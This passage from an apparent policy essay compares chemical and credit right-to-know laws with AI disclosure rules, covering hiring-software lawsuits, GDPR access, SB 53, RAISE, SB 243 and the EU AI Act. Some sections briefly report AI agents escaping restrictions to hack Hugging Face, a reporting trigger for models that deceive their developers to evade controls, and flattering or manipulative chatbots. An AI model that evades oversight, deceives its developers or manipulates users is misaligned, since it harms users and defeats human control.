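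The objection about fear had some merit. In the same poll, 18 per cent of users said they had recently stopped taking the pill, and critics blamed the hearings for unwanted pregnancies. Pregnancy also causes clots, so a woman who gave up the pill and used no other contraception might have increased her risk. But a leaflet with the two British figures would have helped her weigh that risk better than a headline or no information at all.

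### Workers' right to know

In 1977 men at a pesticide plant in Lathrop, California, noticed that few of them had fathered children recently. Their union arranged sperm tests, and many of the men turned out to be sterile or nearly so. The cause was DBCP, a chemical used to kill worms in soil. Its manufacturers, Dow and Shell, had sponsored animal studies that found damage to the testicles. A toxicology journal had published the results in 1961, but nobody had told the workers.

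Unions, local safety groups and the campaigner Ralph Nader's Health Research Group pressed the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to give workers the information directly. In 1980 OSHA gave workers access to their own medical records and records of the substances they had been exposed to. Employers had to keep most of these records for at least thirty years, since many cancers take decades to appear. If nobody had measured a worker's own exposure, the worker could see the exposure records of colleagues doing similar work. Workers could also see any analysis the employer had made from the records, with names removed.

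Employers objected on grounds of cost, trade secrets and medical privacy. The privacy objection was reasonable, and the rule required a worker's written consent before a union could see that person's medical file. A chemical industry association sued to overturn the rule and lost. But OSHA did not require employers to take new measurements, so a firm that had never tested its air had little to disclose.

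Access to records also helps only people who think to ask for them. In January 1981, in the last days of the Carter administration, OSHA proposed labels on chemical containers, which would inform workers without their having to ask. The Reagan administration withdrew the proposal within weeks. Campaigners then sought laws from cities and states, starting with Philadelphia. Chemical companies that faced a different law in each place came to prefer a single federal one.

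OSHA's 1983 rule required chemical manufacturers to assess hazards, label containers and supply safety sheets, and required employers to train their staff. It covered only workers in manufacturing, and let companies keep a chemical's name secret if they disclosed its dangers. OSHA also intended the rule to override stronger state laws. Unions and several states sued, and in 1985 an appeals court narrowed the secrecy provisions and told OSHA to extend the rule to other industries or justify excluding them. OSHA extended it to nearly all industries in 1987.

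Congress never went as far as finding people who had already been exposed. A bill to identify and notify workers at high risk of occupational disease passed the House in 1987 and failed in the Senate the next year.

### Eightfold and the credit-reporting law

In 1970, the year of the pill hearings, Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act. At the time, one firm held files on 45 million people, including details about their drinking and marriages that came largely from neighbours. Employers and lenders bought such reports, and the people described in them often did not know why they had lost a job or a loan. The act gave them the right to see their reports and dispute them.

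Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about nineteen years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for jobs at PayPal through web pages with "eightfold.ai" in the address. She did not get an interview. "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," she told the *New York Times*, as quoted by National Law Review. She and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court in January 2026, and the case later moved to federal court.

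Kistler and Bhaumik argue that Eightfold is a "consumer reporting agency", a firm that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others for a fee. They say its software combines a CV with the employer's data and outside sources such as LinkedIn, and scores the applicant from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The score would be a "consumer report" under the act, whose definition includes information about someone's character or personal characteristics that helps an employer decide whether to hire them.

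If the court agrees, employers using the software would have to tell applicants about the report in a separate document and get their permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, they would have to give that person a copy. Eightfold would have to show applicants their files on request, name its sources and investigate disputed entries. The act sets damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, and a similar California law sets a minimum of $10,000.

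Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April, arguing that it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). It also denies compiling dossiers from outside sources or selling reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The court had apparently not ruled by 1 October, when Mills still treated the question as open (*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, 2026).

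Much may depend on whether the software uses outside data. Software that only compares a CV with a job description looks like the employer's own tool, while a firm that adds facts from elsewhere looks more like the companies Congress had in mind. The federal consumer finance regulator took roughly this view in 2024 guidance, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, as FindLaw notes. Kistler and Bhaumik cite Eightfold's own privacy policy as evidence that it takes data from LinkedIn and GitHub. National Law Review raises another possible defence, an exemption for information about a firm's own dealings with the consumer.

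An opinion article, TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), argues that legislators, not judges stretching an old law, should settle the matter. The act fits some parts of a score better than others. An applicant can prove that a degree is missing from her file, but she would have trouble proving that a score of 2.5 should be a 3, or that she is not an "introvert", one of the labels mentioned in Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). She would at least learn that the score existed.

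Federal courts have also made this right harder to enforce without an injury. The employment law firm Littler explains that since 2016 the Supreme Court has required people suing under the act to show concrete harm. In 2021 the Court applied that test in a case against TransUnion, a credit bureau that had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government security list. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could claim for the false flag. Eightfold allegedly sent its scores to employers, which should help Kistler. If a federal judge still found no concrete harm, the case would go back to the state courts. Littler says state courts are split on whether people suing there must also show concrete harm. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog welcomed a state appeal ruling that they need not.

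New York City's hiring law gives applicants a much smaller right. Employers must notify them ten business days before using the software, but do not have to tell them their scores.

### What Workday's applicants have to prove

Kistler can win without showing that Eightfold's scores are biased. Mobley has to show a disparity and trace it to Workday's software, so he needs data about thousands of other people.

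The court has mostly ruled in his favour in 2026. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over unequal effects, and cited two appeal courts that agree. The judge rejected this, and Law360 reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. In June she also allowed claims under California law by people who live and applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that this makes Workday answerable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. The judge also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of illness, such as gaps for medical leave, but dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans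 because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

Workday told Reuters that the allegations are false and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications", as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. The company also said it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups.

The plaintiffs cannot see those tests. On 29 May a magistrate judge ruled that legal privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. PYMNTS, summarising an article by lawyers at another firm, reports that Workday had to produce the historical data underlying its audits. If so, only the lawyers' selection and the results stay hidden. A company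 can cite its testing in public while withholding the findings from the people it tested for. By contrast, OSHA's 1980 rule generally lets a factory worker see an employer's analysis of exposure at the plant.

The magistrate also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants. Under Workday's contracts, each employer owns its own data, so Workday does not legally control it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The plaintiffs may have to ask the employers one by one. If a right of access depended on who owned the data, a developer could avoid it by writing similar contracts.

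### The drivers' cases and European access rights

European Union law avoids much of this difficulty. Its data protection regulation, the GDPR, lets people ask nearly any organisation that uses their personal data for a copy of that data, which it normally has a month to answer. When a fully automated decision seriously affects them, they can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it.

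Drivers for the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola used these rights in Amsterdam, with support from a British drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a group founded by the former Uber driver James Farrar. The drivers wanted to know how software assigned rides, set fares and chose drivers for dismissal. Uber objected that they were abusing the right of access because they meant to pool the data and use it in employment disputes. In 2021 a district court rejected that objection but turned down many of the requests.

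In April 2023, an appeal court gave the drivers most of what they wanted. It ordered the companies to explain automated decisions about pay, work and dismissal, and to disclose profiles such as the scores they used to detect fraud. The court considered the role of Uber's staff in some dismissals little more than symbolic, although Uber had said that staff reviewed them. It also held that trade secrets could not justify withholding everything. Uber did not fully comply, and that October a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

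In the EU, a software supplier might not avoid disclosure duties by saying that its customer makes the decision, as Eightfold and Workday do. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, on this point. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives the score relies heavily on it.

In February 2025, the same court explained what the person can ask to know. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the credit firm had to describe, in a form the customer could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm claims a trade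 secret, it must give the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer sees. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from access altogether.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse or charge for access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. If this became law, companies would contest requests like that of the Amsterdam drivers, who wanted evidence for a labour dispute. By contrast, a separate directive on platform work requires platforms to tell workers and their representatives about automated systems without waiting for a request. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

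### One file and two hundred files

Suppose hiring software scores applicants from 0 to 5 and gives those over forty half a point less than younger applicants with the same qualifications. A 52-year-old asks for her file and finds a correct work history and a score of 2.5. She would have scored 3 without the penalty, but many younger applicants also get 2.5, and she can find no error to dispute.

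Now suppose that 100 older and 100 equally qualified younger applicants for similar jobs get their files and give copies to a union. The older group averages 2.6 and the younger 3.1, and individual scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 1 point. The standard error, the amount by which luck typically shifts the gap between two such averages, is

√(1² ÷ 100 + 1² ÷ 100) = 0.14.

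The gap of 0.5 is about 3.5 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap that size roughly once in 2,500 tries. With only ten people in each group, chance would produce the same gap about a quarter of the time.

Scores are also more informative than rejections. The union would need about 63 files per group to detect this gap reliably, by the standards used earlier for matched tests. If it knew only who got an interview, and employers interviewed everyone scoring above 4, it would need about 165 per group, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

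Scores in real files would be harder to compare. Eightfold describes its score as a match between a candidate and a particular job, so a 3 for one vacancy may not mean the same as a 3 for another. The union would do best to recruit applicants for the same vacancies and, as with application logs, to recruit them before any of them suspected bias.

Uber drivers have shown that pooling personal data can work. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford, analysed 1.5 million trips from 258 British drivers who had requested their own data. After Uber introduced variable pricing in 2023, its median share of the fare rose from about 25 to 29 per cent, and on some trips it took more than half. No driver could have established this from a single payslip. The drivers were volunteers, so the figures may not hold for every driver, but each driver's records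 covered periods both before and after the change.

The Austrian ruling suggests how one person could learn more from her own file. If a firm must show how different data would change the result, the 52-year-old could ask what her score would be with a different age, which would be a matched test on her own application. The answer might mislead her, because software that is not given her age can still penalise her graduation date. She would need to ask about that as well.

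### What a chatbot user would need to be told

Someone manipulated by a chatbot has usually read every word of the conversation. But the transcript often omits the hidden instructions and the model version, and the user also does not know whether the conversation was part of an experiment or what the developer had inferred about them. A request for personal data under European law might produce the inferences and any record that the user was in an experiment. It is less likely to produce the instructions, because they are not normally information about that user.

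A right that depends on asking would also miss most of the people it was meant for, because contented users have no reason to ask, like women who did not know there was anything to ask their doctors. The notice has to be automatic, and existing notices contain too little information. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Allan Brooks already knew that ChatGPT was software, and it still convinced him that he had made a great discovery.

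A more useful notice would report the exposure without diagnosing the person, following the distinction OSHA drew between exposure records and medical records. OpenAI could have written to everyone who used the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, explained the fault and when it occurred, and linked to each user's own chats from those days. It could also have offered to answer the same questions with the corrected model. A user who had resigned from a job on the flattering model's advice could see whether the corrected model gave the same advice. The comparison would not prove what caused the resignation, but the user could better judge the first model's influence.

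Writing only to people who seem to have been harmed would work less well. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is 700 in every million. Suppose the company's software detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. For every million users, it would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so about six in ten letters would go to the wrong person. A letter suggesting that someone is psychotic could also do harm, even when it is right.

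Developers could fairly object that users would soon ignore notices if they received one for every small change to a model. A duty limited to faults serious enough that the developer withdraws or corrects a version would produce far fewer notices. Like other duties to disclose, it would have to come with a duty to test. A notice weeks later would be too late for a paid recommendation in a chatbot's advice. The user needs to see the payment disclosed beside the recommendation, before buying anything.

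## Public reports required by law

Factory workers could learn from OSHA's labels and safety sheets which chemicals they handled, but people living nearby had no right to see that information. Some campaigners had wanted both groups covered from the start. In 1981 unions and neighbourhood groups persuaded Philadelphia's city council to give workers and residents a right to know what local firms used and released. By the mid-1980s more than two dozen states had passed some kind of right-to-know law, and New Jersey had surveyed its factories about their emissions.

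### Bhopal and the 1986 law

Early on 3 December 1984, about forty tons of methyl isocyanate escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The gas killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands. Union Carbide made the chemical at only one other plant, in the mostly Black community of Institute, West Virginia. A week after the disaster, that plant's manager told reporters it was safe, but the company stopped production there, improved the safety equipment and restarted in May 1985. That August a toxic cloud leaked from the plant, and hospitals treated 134 nearby residents.

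Two months later, David Sarokin and Warren Muir, researchers at the environmental group Inform, called in the *New York Times* for a national inventory of toxic releases. They were concerned with factories' routine emissions. A broad version of the inventory survived in the House of Representatives by one vote that December. By October 1986 the opposition had faded, and both chambers passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act by large majorities.

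The act requires plants that store large amounts of hazardous chemicals to tell state and local officials what they have. A plant must notify emergency officials immediately if more than a set amount of a listed chemical escapes, and for methyl isocyanate that amount is ten pounds. Many plants must also report each year what they released in normal operation, and these reports make up the Toxics Release Inventory. A factory with a permit for every chimney still has to file one, because the duty doesn't depend on an accident, an injury or a broken rule.

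### How the inventory works

A plant must report if it belongs to a covered industry, employs the equivalent of at least ten full-time workers, and handles enough of a listed chemical in a year. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds for making or processing the chemical and 10,000 pounds for other uses, such as cleaning machinery. The thresholds are much lower for substances that build up in the body, such as lead (100 pounds) and dioxins (a tenth of a gram).

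These thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical a plant handles, not the amount it releases. A plant that cleans its machines with 9,000 pounds of solvent and lets all of it evaporate does not have to report, while one that uses 12,000 pounds and recovers nearly all of it does. This lets a regulator use purchase records to check whether a plant must report, without first establishing how much it released.

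The plant then states how many pounds of each chemical it released to air, water and land or sent elsewhere as waste. It may use measurements it already has or, if it has none, a reasonable estimate, and the law does not require it to take new measurements. One common method is to subtract the amount shipped in products from the amount bought. If a plant buys 1,000,000 pounds of a chemical and ships 980,000 pounds in its products, it would report a loss of 20,000 pounds. But if the shipped amount could be off by 1 per cent, the true loss could be between about 10,000 and 30,000 pounds.

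Estimates are a weakness, but they stop a plant from avoiding disclosure by not testing. The plant has to report a number even if it has measured nothing, and it may choose to measure if the standard estimate makes it look worse than it is.

A plant that claims a trade secret may withhold only the chemical's exact name. It must still report the quantity and a general description, such as the class of chemical. When it files, it must also justify the claim to the EPA by showing, among other things, that competitors could not easily identify the chemical themselves. Anyone may ask the agency to review the claim.

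Congress told the EPA to put the data in a computer database open to the public, an unusual instruction in 1986. Residents can look up a plant without hiring a lawyer or explaining why they want to know, and journalists can rank every plant in a state. The figures do not measure how much anyone breathed. A pound of a mild irritant also counts the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen, so the plant at the top of a ranking may not be the most dangerous.

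Citizens can enforce the duty too. Anyone may sue a plant that has failed to file, after giving sixty days' notice. The Supreme Court weakened this power in 1998 in a case against a Chicago steel company that had filed nothing for years and submitted all its overdue forms once it received notice. The Court held that the environmental group could not continue its suit because penalties payable to the government would not repair any injury to the group. A plant can therefore wait until somebody notices and still escape a citizen's lawsuit by filing late, although the public does then get the forms.

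### Warnings that anyone can enforce

In November 1986, a few weeks after the federal act became law, Californians voted for Proposition 65. It requires businesses with ten or more employees to give a clear warning before knowingly exposing anyone to a listed chemical that causes cancer or reproductive harm. The list now has about 900 entries. Businesses need not warn if the exposure is low enough, which for cancer means no more than one extra case among 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. In a lawsuit, the business has to prove that the exposure is low enough.

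In most lawsuits over toxic exposure, missing evidence hurts the injured person's case, but under Proposition 65 a business loses if it cannot show that the exposure it causes is low. This gives businesses a reason to find out how high the exposure is. They can still comply by posting a warning without publishing any figures, whereas California's baby-food law, AB 899, requires producers to publish their measurements.

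State and local prosecutors can sue, and so can any private person who gives sixty days' notice, whether or not they were injured. Penalties run up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and the enforcer keeps a quarter. A group whose laboratory test finds lead in a shop's products can therefore go straight to a legal demand.

The same incentives have produced thousands of notices a year, many from a few law firms, and most of the settlement money goes to lawyers' fees. Businesses often find it cheaper to warn than to test or fight, so Californians see warnings in car parks, hotels and cafés. Until 2018, the signs did not have to name any chemical. Because the warnings appear almost everywhere, they give people little help in choosing where to go or what to buy.

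Courts have also limited what the state can make businesses say. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that forcing makers of the weedkiller glyphosate to give a cancer warning violated their right to free speech, because most regulators did not think the chemical caused cancer. An AI law that required developers to warn of "manipulation" could face the same objection. A duty to report a number, such as the gap between two groups' average scores, would be easier to defend because the firm would not have to endorse a disputed conclusion.

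### California's duty to report AI catastrophes

California's main reporting law for AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), resembles the 1986 act's emergency notices more than the inventory. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", firms that have trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The threshold is based on the computing used in training, whereas a chemical plant's is based on how much of a hazardous substance it handles. The law therefore does not cover a hiring-software company that scores a billion applications with a small specialised model.

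Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the adjustable numbers set in training, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true
- the developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, the model deceives its developer to get round its controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

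A biased score fits none of these. Manipulation hardly fits either, because the law covers deception of a model's developer but not of its users. "Loss of control" is an awkward description of a chatbot that talked someone into suicide, because a flattering chatbot may be behaving exactly as its training encouraged. Lawyers might still argue that it applies.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 2027 the office must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary, with the incidents anonymised and added together. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January. Few firms train models on this scale, so a total of three incidents,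 for example, would not help the users of any one product decide whether to stop using it.

The legislature kept incident reports secret on the grounds that releasing them might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That reason is persuasive for a security hole that nobody has repaired yet, but much less so a year later. Congress faced a similar problem with chemical plants' worst-case accident plans, which terrorists might have used. In 1999 it kept the sensitive parts off the internet but let people read them in federal reading rooms. Secrecy may also encourage frank reporting, though a firm that must report by law needs less encouragement.

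Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report incidents. The act requires the office to review developers' reports but says only that it "may" review the public's. A mother who reported her son's conversations with a chatbot would have no right to an answer, and another parent could not search the portal for similar cases.

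Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't. Users and campaign groups cannot sue to make a developer file a report, although they can sue to make a chemical plant file one.

Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. These redaction rules resemble the inventory's treatment of trade secrets, except that developers need not justify a redaction to a regulator in advance. The act does not require developers to publish tests for bias or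 for harm to users.

### The incident that did not count

The first well-known test of the act came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the act (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

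The state had to use older powers to get more information. The attorney general opened an investigation in September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes the subpoena that followed about a month later. In November the attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). If a break-in at another company falls below the reporting threshold, a slight shift in hiring scores will too.

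Two days after the lawsuit, the governor's office published recommendations for wider incident reporting, mandatory safety standards, outside oversight throughout a model's development, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would still have to pass these proposals. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also mentions two laws the governor had already signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that check AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The register could improve audits for bias, but it does not require anyone to commission one.

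Supporters of the 2025 act regard it as a first step. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that the act generates evidence for later policy, which helps governments avoid choosing between acting too early and waiting too long. They also want California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. On that view, the system mostly needs a government that can read the reports. But someone who has already been harmed needs more than that, since the government may never tell that person what it has learned.

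### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a final version in March 2026, after negotiating changes with legislators. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the changes brought the Act's thresholds and definitions close to those in California's law. The two laws differ most in how quickly developers must report. Under the RAISE Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did.

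The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that they are also exempt from public-records requests. The office will produce an anonymised summary from January 2028. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets members of the public report incidents, but they cannot sue. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team in November.

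Bias and manipulation fall outside this act for the same reasons as in California. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most other state AI laws and bills concern discrimination or consumer protection, while this one concerns catastrophe. However, the new office can write rules that add to what developers must report or publish, including information after an incident. It could use that power to publish accounts of individual incidents once the danger has passed. Extending that power to hiring scores would be much harder, since the act applies only to frontier developers.

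Illinois has become the third state with such a law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) suggests that states could share confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help officials spot a pattern, but the public would not see the reports.

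### Can Washington override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, as National Law Review notes. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, which takes a valid federal law, usually an act of Congress, and a court to apply it. The administration has sought such an act, but Trump's autumn 2026 safety framework relies on companies to regulate themselves. In November, California and New York were preparing to do more under their own laws.

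SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets a developer report under a federal standard instead if California judges that standard at least as strict. The federal standard need not require developers to send anything to California, so the reports could end up going only to the federal government.

The 1986 chemical law left states and cities free to demand more disclosure, which mattered because the campaign for the inventory had grown out of local laws. But SB 53 forbids California's cities and counties to pass new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Local governments can still legislate about hiring bias or companion chatbots, where an affected community would probably want to start.

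### Yearly reports on suicidal users

California's SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, comes closer to routine reporting. The governor signed it in October 2025, and most of it took effect in January 2026. Companies that run these chatbots must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must publish it. Under the law as passed, from July 2027 they must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and the office must post the data online.

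A public yearly count has some of the inventory's advantages. The firm must file even if no user has complained, and outsiders can compare firms. But the count measures the firm's response, which can be small for a good reason or a bad one. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 suicidal users in a year, and one detects 9,000 of them while the other detects 2,000. If each refers everyone it detects, the safer chatbot will have four and a half times as many referrals, and a newspaper ranking the two would probably rate it as the more dangerous one.

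The report would be more informative if it also included the total number of users and an independent estimate of how many suicidal users the software missed. The law requires firms to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking, which could help produce that estimate.

The report covers manipulation only where it overlaps with suicide. If a chatbot uses guilt to stop a lonely person from logging off, its operator has nothing to report unless the conversation turns to self-harm. The law does not cover biased scores. Unlike the frontier laws, SB 243 lets an injured user sue, for at least $1,000 per violation. This right is narrower than the one in Proposition 65, because the violation must have injured the plaintiff. A parents' group that had only run tests, as ParentsTogether Action did with Character.AI, could not sue based on the results.

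### Serious incidents in Europe

Europe's AI Act has the broadest reporting trigger. Providers of "high-risk" systems, which include most hiring software, must report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination in hiring. A provider could therefore have to report a model that unlawfully marks down older applicants, even though nobody has died and no computer has been hacked.

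A provider normally has 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it, or ten if someone has died. An employer that uses the software and discovers a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities. When a report concerns fundamental rights, the authority passes it on to the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality agencies. But *Whose Risks Count?* points out that under the act these reports do not go to the public, so the rejected applicants might never hear of them.

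The trigger also depends on somebody establishing a breach. A factory knows whether it bought 10,000 pounds of solvent, but a hiring-software company discovers a disparity only if it compares groups, and it may then persuade itself that the gap has a lawful explanation and need not be reported. An annual table of average scores by age group would avoid this problem, because the company would not have to conclude that it had committed a breach.

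None of this is likely to affect hiring software soon, because a 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Chatbots come under a separate part of the act, which has applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the accompanying code of practice sets deadlines according to severity. The code counts serious harm to mental health as a serious incident, so a delusion that put a user in hospital might qualify. But someone would have to connect the illness to the conversation, and the developer usually does not know what happened to the user afterward.

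### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's hiring-software law is the closest thing to a Toxics Release Inventory for bias. Employers must publish audit results for anyone to read, even if no applicant has complained. In the 2024 study, 155 students found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants.

Three differences from the inventory help explain the poor result. An outsider can estimate from a plant's size and products whether it should be reporting, but cannot tell whether the city's law covers an employer's software. The inventory also collects every form in a single database, while in New York the students had to search employers' websites one at a time. Finally, citizens cannot bring the kind of lawsuit against employers that chemical plants face for failing to file. The city's consumer agency enforces the law, and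 for the first two years it mostly waited for complaints.

In December 2025 state auditors reported that the agency had received only two complaints between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants cannot complain about a missing audit if they do not know that software scored their applications. When the auditors called the city's helpline to ask about hiring software, staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place. The agency had checked 32 companies itself and found one apparent violation. The auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17.

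Even with full compliance, the audits would miss some discrimination because they cover only sex, race and ethnicity. Derek Mobley's claim that software disadvantages applicants over forty could be correct without any audit showing it.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who can read it | Who can enforce it | Bias or manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Handling enough of a listed chemical | Anyone | The EPA or any citizen | Does not apply to AI |
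| Proposition 65 (a warning) | Exposing people to a listed chemical | The people exposed | Prosecutors or any private person | Does not apply to AI |
| SB 53 and RAISE | A catastrophe, or certain thefts, losses of control and deceptions | State officials; the public may see totals | The attorney general | Neither, in almost all cases |
| SB 243 | The end of each year, from 2027 | Anyone | Injured users | Only conversations about suicide |
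| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights | Authorities | Authorities | Unlawful bias, and manipulation that does serious harm |
| New York City audits | Use of covered hiring software | Anyone | The city | Bias by sex, race and ethnicity |

### What companies tell their investors

An older duty covers AI companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including those that sell shares on American stock markets, whatever their products do. They must publish their material risks every year and can be liable for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, a standard called financial materiality. Its defenders argue that harms to other people eventually affect investors too, through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. The alternative, impact materiality, would make companies disclose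 serious effects on people even if those effects never cost the company money, and double materiality requires both kinds of disclosure.

The two standards differ most for small harms to many people. Suppose a company with $100 billion in yearly revenue runs a chatbot that manipulates 100,000 users into spending $50 each on things they don't want. The users lose $5 million, which is 0.005 per cent of the company's revenue, and the company may even profit. An investor has little reason to care, but someone applying impact materiality would consider the harm to the 100,000 users.

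In *Whose Risks Count?*, Simeon Allmendinger and colleagues compared 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings from 328 companies to see which harms reach investors. They sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, the company responsible had filed both before and afterwards, which let them check whether it had mentioned that type of risk in a filing before the incident, in its next filing, or in neither.

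In half the cases (950) it was neither. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, in which a system made errors, broke down or came under attack, but for only 2 per cent of social system harms, such as damage to the supply of reliable news or to democracy. For instance, Alphabet had warned investors about the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent.

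A company that lists many risks will match some incidents by chance, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents a thousand times. Chance alone would have put 29 per cent of the social harms under a risk type the company had already disclosed, but only 1 per cent were. The gap also appeared within single companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so it does not arise merely because careless companies cause different kinds of harm from careful ones.

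Discrimination falls in between. Companies had not disclosed the risk beforehand in more than half of such incidents, though they have improved since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A rejected applicant can sue, which may explain why companies disclose discrimination more often than harm to society as a whole. In 82 discrimination incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and it did so afterwards in only one case. Companies that used someone else's AI, such as employers using hiring software, had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 24 per cent of incidents, compared with 58 per cent for companies that supplied the AI.

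Manipulation is harder to find in the results. The category that mentions it consists mainly of fraud by outsiders, such as fake celebrity advertisements on Facebook. Companion chatbots fit better under overreliance and unsafe use. Tesla discloses that risk for its driver-assistance features, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap largely do not mention it for their chatbots.

Even the covered half contains little that an injured person could use. Companies usually warned that something might happen, but Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported the incident itself in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that an incident involving them had already happened. The matching of warnings to incidents was also generous, since one general sentence about biased AI would count as covering every later case of discrimination.

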